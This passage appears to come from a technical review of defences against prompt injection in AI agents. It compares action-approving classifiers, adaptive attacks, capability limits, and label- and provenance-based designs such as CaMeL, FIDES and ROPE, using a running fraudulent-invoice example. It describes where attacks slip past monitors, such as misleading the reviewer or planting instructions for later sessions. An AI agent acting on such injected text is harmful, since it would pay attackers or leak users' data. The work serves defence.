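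Both reviewers in the table use Claude Sonnet 5, and the ranges cover the two agents. ARGUS never reviews final messages to the user, which count here as allowed, so the last two columns give the fairer comparison.

| Reviewer | Attack actions blocked | Other actions blocked | Attack actions blocked, tool calls only | Other actions blocked, tool calls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | 86% | 6–8% | 87–88% | 7% |
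| ARGUS | 44–47% | 16–33% | 75–78% | 20–48% |

Using GPT-5.5, PAA blocked 89 per cent of the attack actions in Claude Code but only 68 per cent in Codex. It also blocked 14 to 22 per cent of legitimate actions. A simpler rule that blocks every action influenced by a source an attacker could write to would have blocked 84 to 100 per cent of legitimate actions.

False blocks accumulate over a run, as false alarms do. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA would have interrupted 5 to 7 per cent of the harmless runs that took an action with outside or lasting effects, and withheld the finished result in 8 to 14 per cent of harmless runs. Those runs had only about three reviewed actions each. The invoice agent makes 20 payments a month. If each payment had an independent 7 per cent chance of being falsely blocked, about 77 per cent of months would include at least one false block.

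The researchers replayed recorded runs, so they didn't measure whether an agent recovers after a block. They also didn't test attacks aimed at the reviewer. PAA has to read the attacker's text to trace its influence, so the payload could mislead the reviewer as well as the agent.

### Automated approval in products

Claude Code's auto mode avoids that risk by withholding most of the history from the classifier that approves actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, where payloads arrive, or the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. The separate filter on tool results only adds a warning.

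This check works well when an action is wrong whatever prompted it, such as sending passwords to an unknown website. It works less well when a document's contents determine whether the action is right. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. An account number from an invoice would raise the same problem.

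The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, which wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of harmless calls. It then reasons about the flagged calls, which reduces the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but also makes it miss more dangerous calls. The complete process missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action.

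Even if only 0.4 per cent of safe calls are wrongly blocked, a run of 200 checked calls would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block. Auto mode limits the disruption by returning the reason for the block to the agent, which can then look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there. A long job can therefore survive a few false blocks, but an injected agent also gets several chances to find an action that passes the check.

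Auto mode also checks work before the agent hands it to a sub-agent, because inside the sub-agent the main agent's instruction looks like the user's. But in the design Anthropic describes, edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, so an agent could still save a planted instruction there for a later session to read.

A command's effects can also be unclear from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command overwrote source code and the other deleted three database tables. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and showing the reviewer what changed. In both cases this revealed the damage, and the agent then finished the task safely.

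The independent test in which no injection succeeded against auto mode is weak evidence that the reviewer works. Anthropic reports that the same attacks, which an outside firm had tuned to an older model, succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on its newer models without safeguards, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The results for Codex are more informative, because its automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0 to 5.8 per cent. In a separate exercise with the safety organisation Apollo Research, improvements to auto mode lowered the share of artificial attacks it missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

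### Attackers who adapt, and the case for layers

A defence that does well against fixed attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or injections. The defences included special prompts, training, filters and checks based on hidden signals. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted it to that defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against a version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.

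He and colleagues also used an adaptive attack, which succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time against a version of SecAlign. But their attacking model was small, and it succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against the same target model without the defence. Their low rates for PIPETTE might therefore also rise against a stronger attacker.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and feedback on every attempt, including a filter's confidence scores in some tests. Few real attackers have all this. On a selected set of cases, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while contest participants collectively succeeded in every case.

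Anthropic replies that a defence need not be perfect if an attack has to get past several. A payload must evade the filter, steer the agent, and produce an action that a reviewer who never saw the payload considers safe. Suppose the filter misses 20 per cent of payloads, the agent follows 10 per cent of those, and the reviewer passes 20 per cent of the resulting actions. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the filter and reviewer, and the attacker needs 250 attempts on average instead of ten. Even an attacker who rehearses in private has to make the extra attempts.

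Combining layers of defence helps less when the layers miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not stop their attacks, though they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Filters that read the same text can miss the same attacks, whereas layers that use different information should fail together less often. But some payloads, such as the false account number on the packaging company's invoice, are hard for every layer to catch. If each of the three layers independently misses such a payload 90 per cent of the time, it gets past all three 73 per cent of the time.

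## Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Training, filters and reviewers are all meant to lower the chance that a payload fools a model. Other defences are built on the assumption that some payload eventually will, and they use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can then do. This suits long runs because, if software makes an action impossible, $p$ and $P_n$ in the exposure formula are both zero for that action, however large $n$ becomes.

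### Which abilities an agent may combine

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one prevents the theft. External communication is harder to remove than it looks, because loading an image or showing the user a link can carry data out. A single tool can supply all three. For example, one GitHub connector could read public reports filed by strangers, open private repositories, and publish changes containing data from those repositories.

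The attack using a false account number on the packaging company's invoice steals no data, so an agent could lack part of the trifecta and still pay the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case because it restricts changes of state as well as external communication. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

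The invoice agent has all three properties. Its owner could apply the rule in three ways.

| Property removed | What the invoice agent would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Pay only from details that staff have checked and entered | Staff read the invoices |
| Sensitive access | Process the invoices in a test system with no real account | The agent pays nobody |
| Changing state freely | Prepare payments for the owner to confirm | The owner answers questions |

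In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. He later added an objection that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, when an agent with no access to private data can still do harm if untrusted text triggers its actions. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst outcomes and warns that a design that satisfies it can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

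Meta's rule applies within one session, and Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session. But a false claim that a long-running agent saved in memory survives into the new session, so the agent may still be processing untrusted input even if it opens no outside documents there. Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to sensitive systems, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains that access. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the agent's context.

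### Fixing the plan first

An agent can keep all three properties more safely if it decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted text. An ordinary agent chooses each action from its whole context, $a_t = \pi(D, U, H_t, O_t)$. A plan-first agent chooses all its actions from the trusted part:

$$(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T) = \pi(D, U)$$

Some of these actions have blanks that later observations fill in. The invoice agent might plan to list the month's invoices and, for each one, open the attachment, copy the amount and account number, look up the supplier and pay.

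When the packaging company's attachment includes an invitation to check the new bank details on a web page, the agent doesn't open the page, because the plan has no such step. For the same reason, planted text can't make the agent forward the owner's contacts or edit the supplier list. But the payment step takes the account number from the invoice, so the attacker gets the money without changing the plan's steps.

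### CaMeL: labels on every value

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, restricts the values as well as the steps. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how CaMeL works. Applied to the invoices, the process would run like this:

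1. A privileged model reads the owner's request, and no outside text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, a quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the fact. This model has no tools and can't send instructions back to the privileged one.
4. The interpreter stores the returned value with labels that record its sources and who may read it.
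5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the values and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

If the policy accepts account numbers only from the owner or the firm's own records, the check at step 5 rejects the false number, but it also rejects the genuine number of any supplier whose details appear only on its invoice. A policy that accepts numbers from invoices would accept both. CaMeL can reliably enforce either policy, but somebody has to choose which one to use.

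On AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark for prompt injection in agents, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance there as comparable to an undefended agent's, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in completed tasks from CaMeL and similar designs at up to 30 per cent. They add that the usual comparison is unfair to these designs, because the defended agent must finish without human help while the undefended one may take any number of risky actions.

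CaMeL did far worse on *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks. *ROPE* reports tests with four models in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks, even with no attack present. None of the four was a recent leading model, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will reduce performance less as models get better at planning and writing code. But better programming can't help when a task needs a step that nobody could foresee from the request.

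Another difficulty, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), is that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers injections that pass from one agent to another. CaMeL treats planted text as untrusted when it arrives in a tool result, but if an agent gives that text to another agent as a task, the untrusted label has to be passed along too. Otherwise the second agent would mistake the text for a trusted request, as sub-agents in Claude Code can.

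### How labels spread

Information-flow control, a method from ordinary computer security, gives rules for combining labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$) and has a set $R$ of people who may read it. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as

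$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it. FIDES policies then permit a consequential action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, and they let data go only to people allowed to read it.

Nobody can yet trace exactly which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so the basic version assumes that all of them did. Once any outside text enters the context, the whole context is permanently untrusted. For the invoice agent, this would happen at step 1, because the inbox listing contains subject lines that strangers wrote. After that, the agent could not make any of the twenty payments by itself, although nineteen of the invoices are genuine.

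If a share $u$ of observations is untrusted and they arrive independently, the chance that the context is still trusted after $T$ observations is $(1-u)^T$. If one observation in 100 is untrusted, a Copilot session of 111 tool calls, the 90th percentile in the data from Liu and colleagues, would end with an untrusted context about 67 per cent of the time. An agent that reads widely would therefore soon lose permission to do much, even if nobody attacks it.

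FIDES delays the loss by hiding untrusted text in variables. The planning model sees a placeholder instead of an email, and can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the contents. It can also have a quarantined model summarise the email and store the summary in another variable. A payload in the email could still corrupt the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it couldn't determine which tool the planning model calls next. If the planning model reads a variable's contents, its context still becomes untrusted.

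Costa and colleagues also propose letting the planning model see only a yes-or-no answer about a text hidden from it, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker who controls the email then controls only one bit of what the planner sees. If the planner always responds the same way to the same input and sees $k$ such answers, untrusted text can steer it into at most $2^k$ plans. That number grows fast as $k$ increases, but the planner still writes every plan, so the attacker can't add a new one.

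The following results are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed with no attack present. The evaluated version of FIDES did not include the restricted answers.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
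| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text stopped most attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. Across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 50 per cent. Many of the banking failures were unavoidable under the policy, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and act on it. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss, raising the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41 to 68 per cent.

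The zeros mean only that no injection broke the policy; injections could still have affected the agent in other ways. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspection. Their reasons for such removals include messages that the policy allowed and planted text that changed the agent's wording but not its actions. They had also labelled every field used in AgentDojo's attacks as untrusted, so the labels covered every entry point in the test, but a company labelling its own data would not have a list of the fields attackers will use.

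Hiding text can also lead an agent to act on too little evidence. In one banking task, a user asked the agent to change their password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the agent judged by amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password.

### The conflict with re-planning

Re-planning is useful because an observation can show that the plan was wrong, but an injection uses the same route to change the plan. If the agent's steps can't depend on what it reads, a payload can't redirect it, but the agent also can't adapt when a checkout page requires it to log in first.

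*AgentDyn* tests this conflict directly. In every task, the agent has to change its plan during the run and follow an instruction in third-party text. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing a change of plan. In a typical AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay the bill in a named file, and it can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. Costa and colleagues' classification implies a broader category of about 20 tasks, in which the right steps or the answer depend on the data. By either count, a defence can do well on AgentDojo while allowing very little re-planning.

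*ROPE* describes how two earlier designs fail even when no attacker is involved. DRIFT makes a plan from the user's request and has a model judge later departures from it. In one example, a user wanted a document summarised and the summary sent to Lily, who had emailed a link to the document. DRIFT guessed Lily's address before reading her email, then rejected the real address because it didn't match the guess, and the summary went to the guessed address. PFI hides untrusted content from the planning model. In the other example, a user wanted SSH keys, which identify a computer to a server, sent to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the model invented one and sent the keys there.

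### Letting a person vouch for a text

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to allow some re-planning with fewer human approvals. The planning model receives the policy for each tool and the current label of its context, so it can look for actions that won't be blocked. Before opening a hidden text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

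The agent can then ask the user to endorse the text. If the user agrees, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent can read it and re-plan without losing any permissions. For an email listing ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of giving ten separate approvals. If no consequential action will follow, the agent can skip the question and let its context become untrusted.

The next table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The last column gives the total number of approvals or endorsements needed across all the tasks the agent completed. PRUDENTIA's total is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction.

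| Agent | Tasks completed without human help | Human decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary, approval only where a policy check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With a newer model, o4-mini, and no limit on human help, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 human decisions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent, against 75.7 per cent). The evidence that PRUDENTIA needs less human help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it completes more tasks.

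PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, without asking the user anything. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the website. But WASP doesn't test re-planning, because its only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading the untrusted text.

The main weakness is that the person may approve a harmful action. Kolluri and colleagues measured the number of decisions in runs without attacks, and their security claim assumes that the person stops every harmful action they are asked to review. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of the improper ones. A mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a single mistaken approval, because it covers everything in the document. If the owner endorses the packaging company's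 invoice, the false account number becomes trusted data for the rest of the run.

### ROPE: checking where a value came from

ROPE, published in August 2026, leaves the agent free to read everything and change its plan. It restricts the values that can go into dangerous tool calls. *ROPE* describes one preparatory step and three that follow for each task:

1. Before the agent goes into use, developers list every tool that changes something and every sensitive parameter, such as the recipient of a payment. Each parameter gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
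2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads only the request and trusted facts about the user's account. It notes which sources the user named and adjusts the rules to fit the task.
3. As the agent works, a labelling program records the origin of each text. It uses information from the platform, such as an email's verified sender, and never considers what the text says.
4. Before a tool changes anything, another program checks each sensitive value against its rule and blocks the call if any value fails.

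The rules can accept values from three kinds of trusted origin: the user's request and identity, an authenticated source that the user named, and the user's own records. Let $A(m)$ be the origins that rule $m$ accepts, and $C_t(a)$ the texts from origin $a$ available at step $t$. The rule admits a value $v$ if

$$v \preceq c \quad \text{for at least one text } c \in \bigcup_{a \in A(m)} C_t(a)$$

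Here $v \preceq c$ means that $c$ contains $v$ as a complete item, so evil.com isn't allowed just because a trusted text mentions notevil.com. The rules stay fixed during the task while the trusted texts accumulate, so the agent can use an address it only discovers at step 40.

Text that an attacker can write never enters $C_t(a)$, so a value that appears only in such text can't pass the check. Rewording the payload can't change this, although it can change which calls the agent attempts. The proof holds only if the platform records origins truthfully, the developers' list of sensitive parameters is complete, and the user's records stay free of values planted by an attacker. If the agent could copy an account number from an invoice into the supplier list, that number would pass the check next month. ROPE therefore requires the check on anything written to a record to be at least as strict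 as the check on its later use. Compaction doesn't weaken the protection, because the labels are outside the model's context and nothing the agent writes can change them.

In the invoice example, ROPE would treat the attachment as untrusted. If the rule required account numbers to come from the firm's payment records, the agent could pay the suppliers whose details hadn't changed, but a payment to the false account would fail. But the attacker controls the packaging company's real mailbox. If the owner had named the company as a source and the attacker put the new number in the body of an email, the platform would correctly report the sender and the check would pass.

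### Results on staged attacks and open-ended tasks

No attack succeeded against ROPE on AgentLAB's released task-injection cases, with about 250 cases tested on each of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B). On Qwen3-235B, the same attacks succeeded 25.4 per cent of the time against DRIFT and 15.1 per cent against Progent. *ROPE* argues that spreading an attack over several steps can change what the agent reads and when, but not where a value came from. For example, the attacker's account number still has to come from text the attacker could write.

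That argument holds for attacks that need a new value, but staging can also give an agent a false reason to use a genuine one. The dishonest supplier who wants the invoice agent to pay a bill twice needs no new account number, because the right one is already in the firm's records. The repeated refund that Liu, Han and colleagues produced needed no new value either. *ROPE* acknowledges that an attacker may steer an agent towards the wrong choice among accepted values. The test also left out AgentLAB's objective drifting, where the harm is a poor choice of product and need not involve an outside value.

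The researchers then compared ROPE with other defences on *AgentDyn*. The ranges cover the same three models and GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7–65.0% | 33.2–57.6% | 37.4–61.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PFI | 5.0–15.0% | 2.6–14.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Progent | 1.7–10.0% | 4.1–16.0% | 1.7–17.1% |
| DRIFT | 18.3–31.7% | 12.4–31.9% | 0.8–7.1% |
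| MELON | 5.0–11.7% | 3.5–19.1% | 1.3–2.8% |
| ROPE | 21.7–45.0% | 17.2–38.1% | 0.2–0.3% |

ROPE completed more tasks than the other designs in the table, and only CaMeL and, on one model, PFI had a lower attack success rate. The paper's headline figure, that ROPE keeps up to 84 per cent of an undefended agent's completed tasks, is for GPT-4o, and the share on Gemini 2.5 Flash is 59 per cent. Security was also a little weaker on AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 3.7 to 4.6 per cent of the time.

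Attacks adapted to the defence gained little against ROPE, as expected from the proof about rewording. On AgentDojo, they raised the attack success rate against ROPE by at most 0.4 percentage points. On *AgentDyn*, they raised the rate against DRIFT from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent with Qwen3-235B. DRIFT relies on a model to judge the agent's behaviour, and a payload can influence that judgement.

### MELON: running the agent again without the request

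The MELON defence reruns the agent with the user's request masked and flags any tool call that appears in both runs, because the outside text alone was apparently enough to cause it. For example, an injected order to forward the owner's contacts would probably produce the same call in both runs, so MELON would flag it.

MELON reduced the success rate of AgentLAB's task injection attacks to between 0 and 0.4 per cent, close to ROPE's zero. But under attack, the agent completed only 13.9 to 26.8 per cent of the user's tasks with MELON, compared with 40.9 to 47.2 per cent with ROPE. In the static AgentDojo tests, MELON reduced task completion only slightly when no attack was present. Under attack, it cut the share of completed tasks from 43.2 to 24.6 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and from 41.5 to 15.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it also flagged legitimate calls.

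MELON has particular trouble when a document properly determines the next action. If a checkout page asks the agent to log in, the agent may do so whether or not it can see the user's request. MELON would then flag a step the task requires. This is consistent with its low scores on *AgentDyn*, where every task contains a helpful instruction like this. MELON also runs the agent twice, which adds computation that grows with the length of the job.

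### Attacks that stay within the policy

Excluding adaptive attacks, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE across all the models on AgentDojo and *AgentDyn*. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, which recommended a hotel the attacker was promoting. ROPE didn't block these attacks because it checks tool calls, not answers.

In another 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. In one, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a certain link, and the agent sent her both the summary and the link. Alice was the right recipient, and no rule about where data comes from can specify what a free-form message should contain.

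In the last seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write. The genuine and false values then had the same origin, so a policy could only accept both or refuse both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the same limit for notices an agent can't check. ROPE normally refuses both values. In one task without an attack, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill according to the instructions in the bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment.

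Such refusals explain many, but fewer than half, of ROPE's failures on ordinary tasks. Of 411 runs without an attack, 215 failed, and ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, a legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written. Most of the runs that failed without a blocked call also failed when the agent had no defence.

These remaining attacks can accumulate over a long run like any others. A policy eliminates the chance of compromise only for the actions and values it covers. The safety of an agent's recommendations and messages still depends on how well the model resists injected instructions.

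### Who writes the policies

In the tests of ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list of sensitive parameters for each setting, and the researchers reviewed it. If the list omits a sensitive parameter, the guarantee doesn't cover it. The list also has to change whenever the agent gets a new tool, which is inconvenient for users who connect tools from many suppliers. CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all trust the tools and their descriptions, so they don't protect against a malicious supplier.

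The router then has to interpret each request. With Opus 4.8 as the router and GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks on *AgentDyn* succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the rate was 5.8 per cent, because it relaxed 67 of the default rules, compared with two for Opus. Developers can forbid the router to relax any rule. With this restriction, no attacks succeeded with any of the four routers tested, but the agent completed only 15 to 18 per cent of tasks with the three cheaper routers, compared with 36.7 per cent with Opus and no restriction.

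Labels also depend on information that many platforms don't pass on. An email system may verify the sender, and a bank can separate its own transaction records from a description the payer typed. A web page usually arrives as one undivided block, so the safe choice is to label all of it untrusted, which again restricts what the agent can do.

Some requests barely specify the task. In one *AgentDyn* request, the user says only that John has emailed about updating a repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. A policy can require the email to come from John's verified address, but the steps still come from the email. *AgentDyn* has eight requests of this kind, three of which no model completed, with or without a defence.

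Long jobs tend to have the same problem, because a short request has to cover many steps. For example, "Pay this month's invoices" contains no amounts, account numbers or names. The agent can look up existing suppliers' account numbers in the firm's records, but a new supplier's number appears only on its first invoice. The agent then has to trust that number, refuse to pay, or ask the owner.
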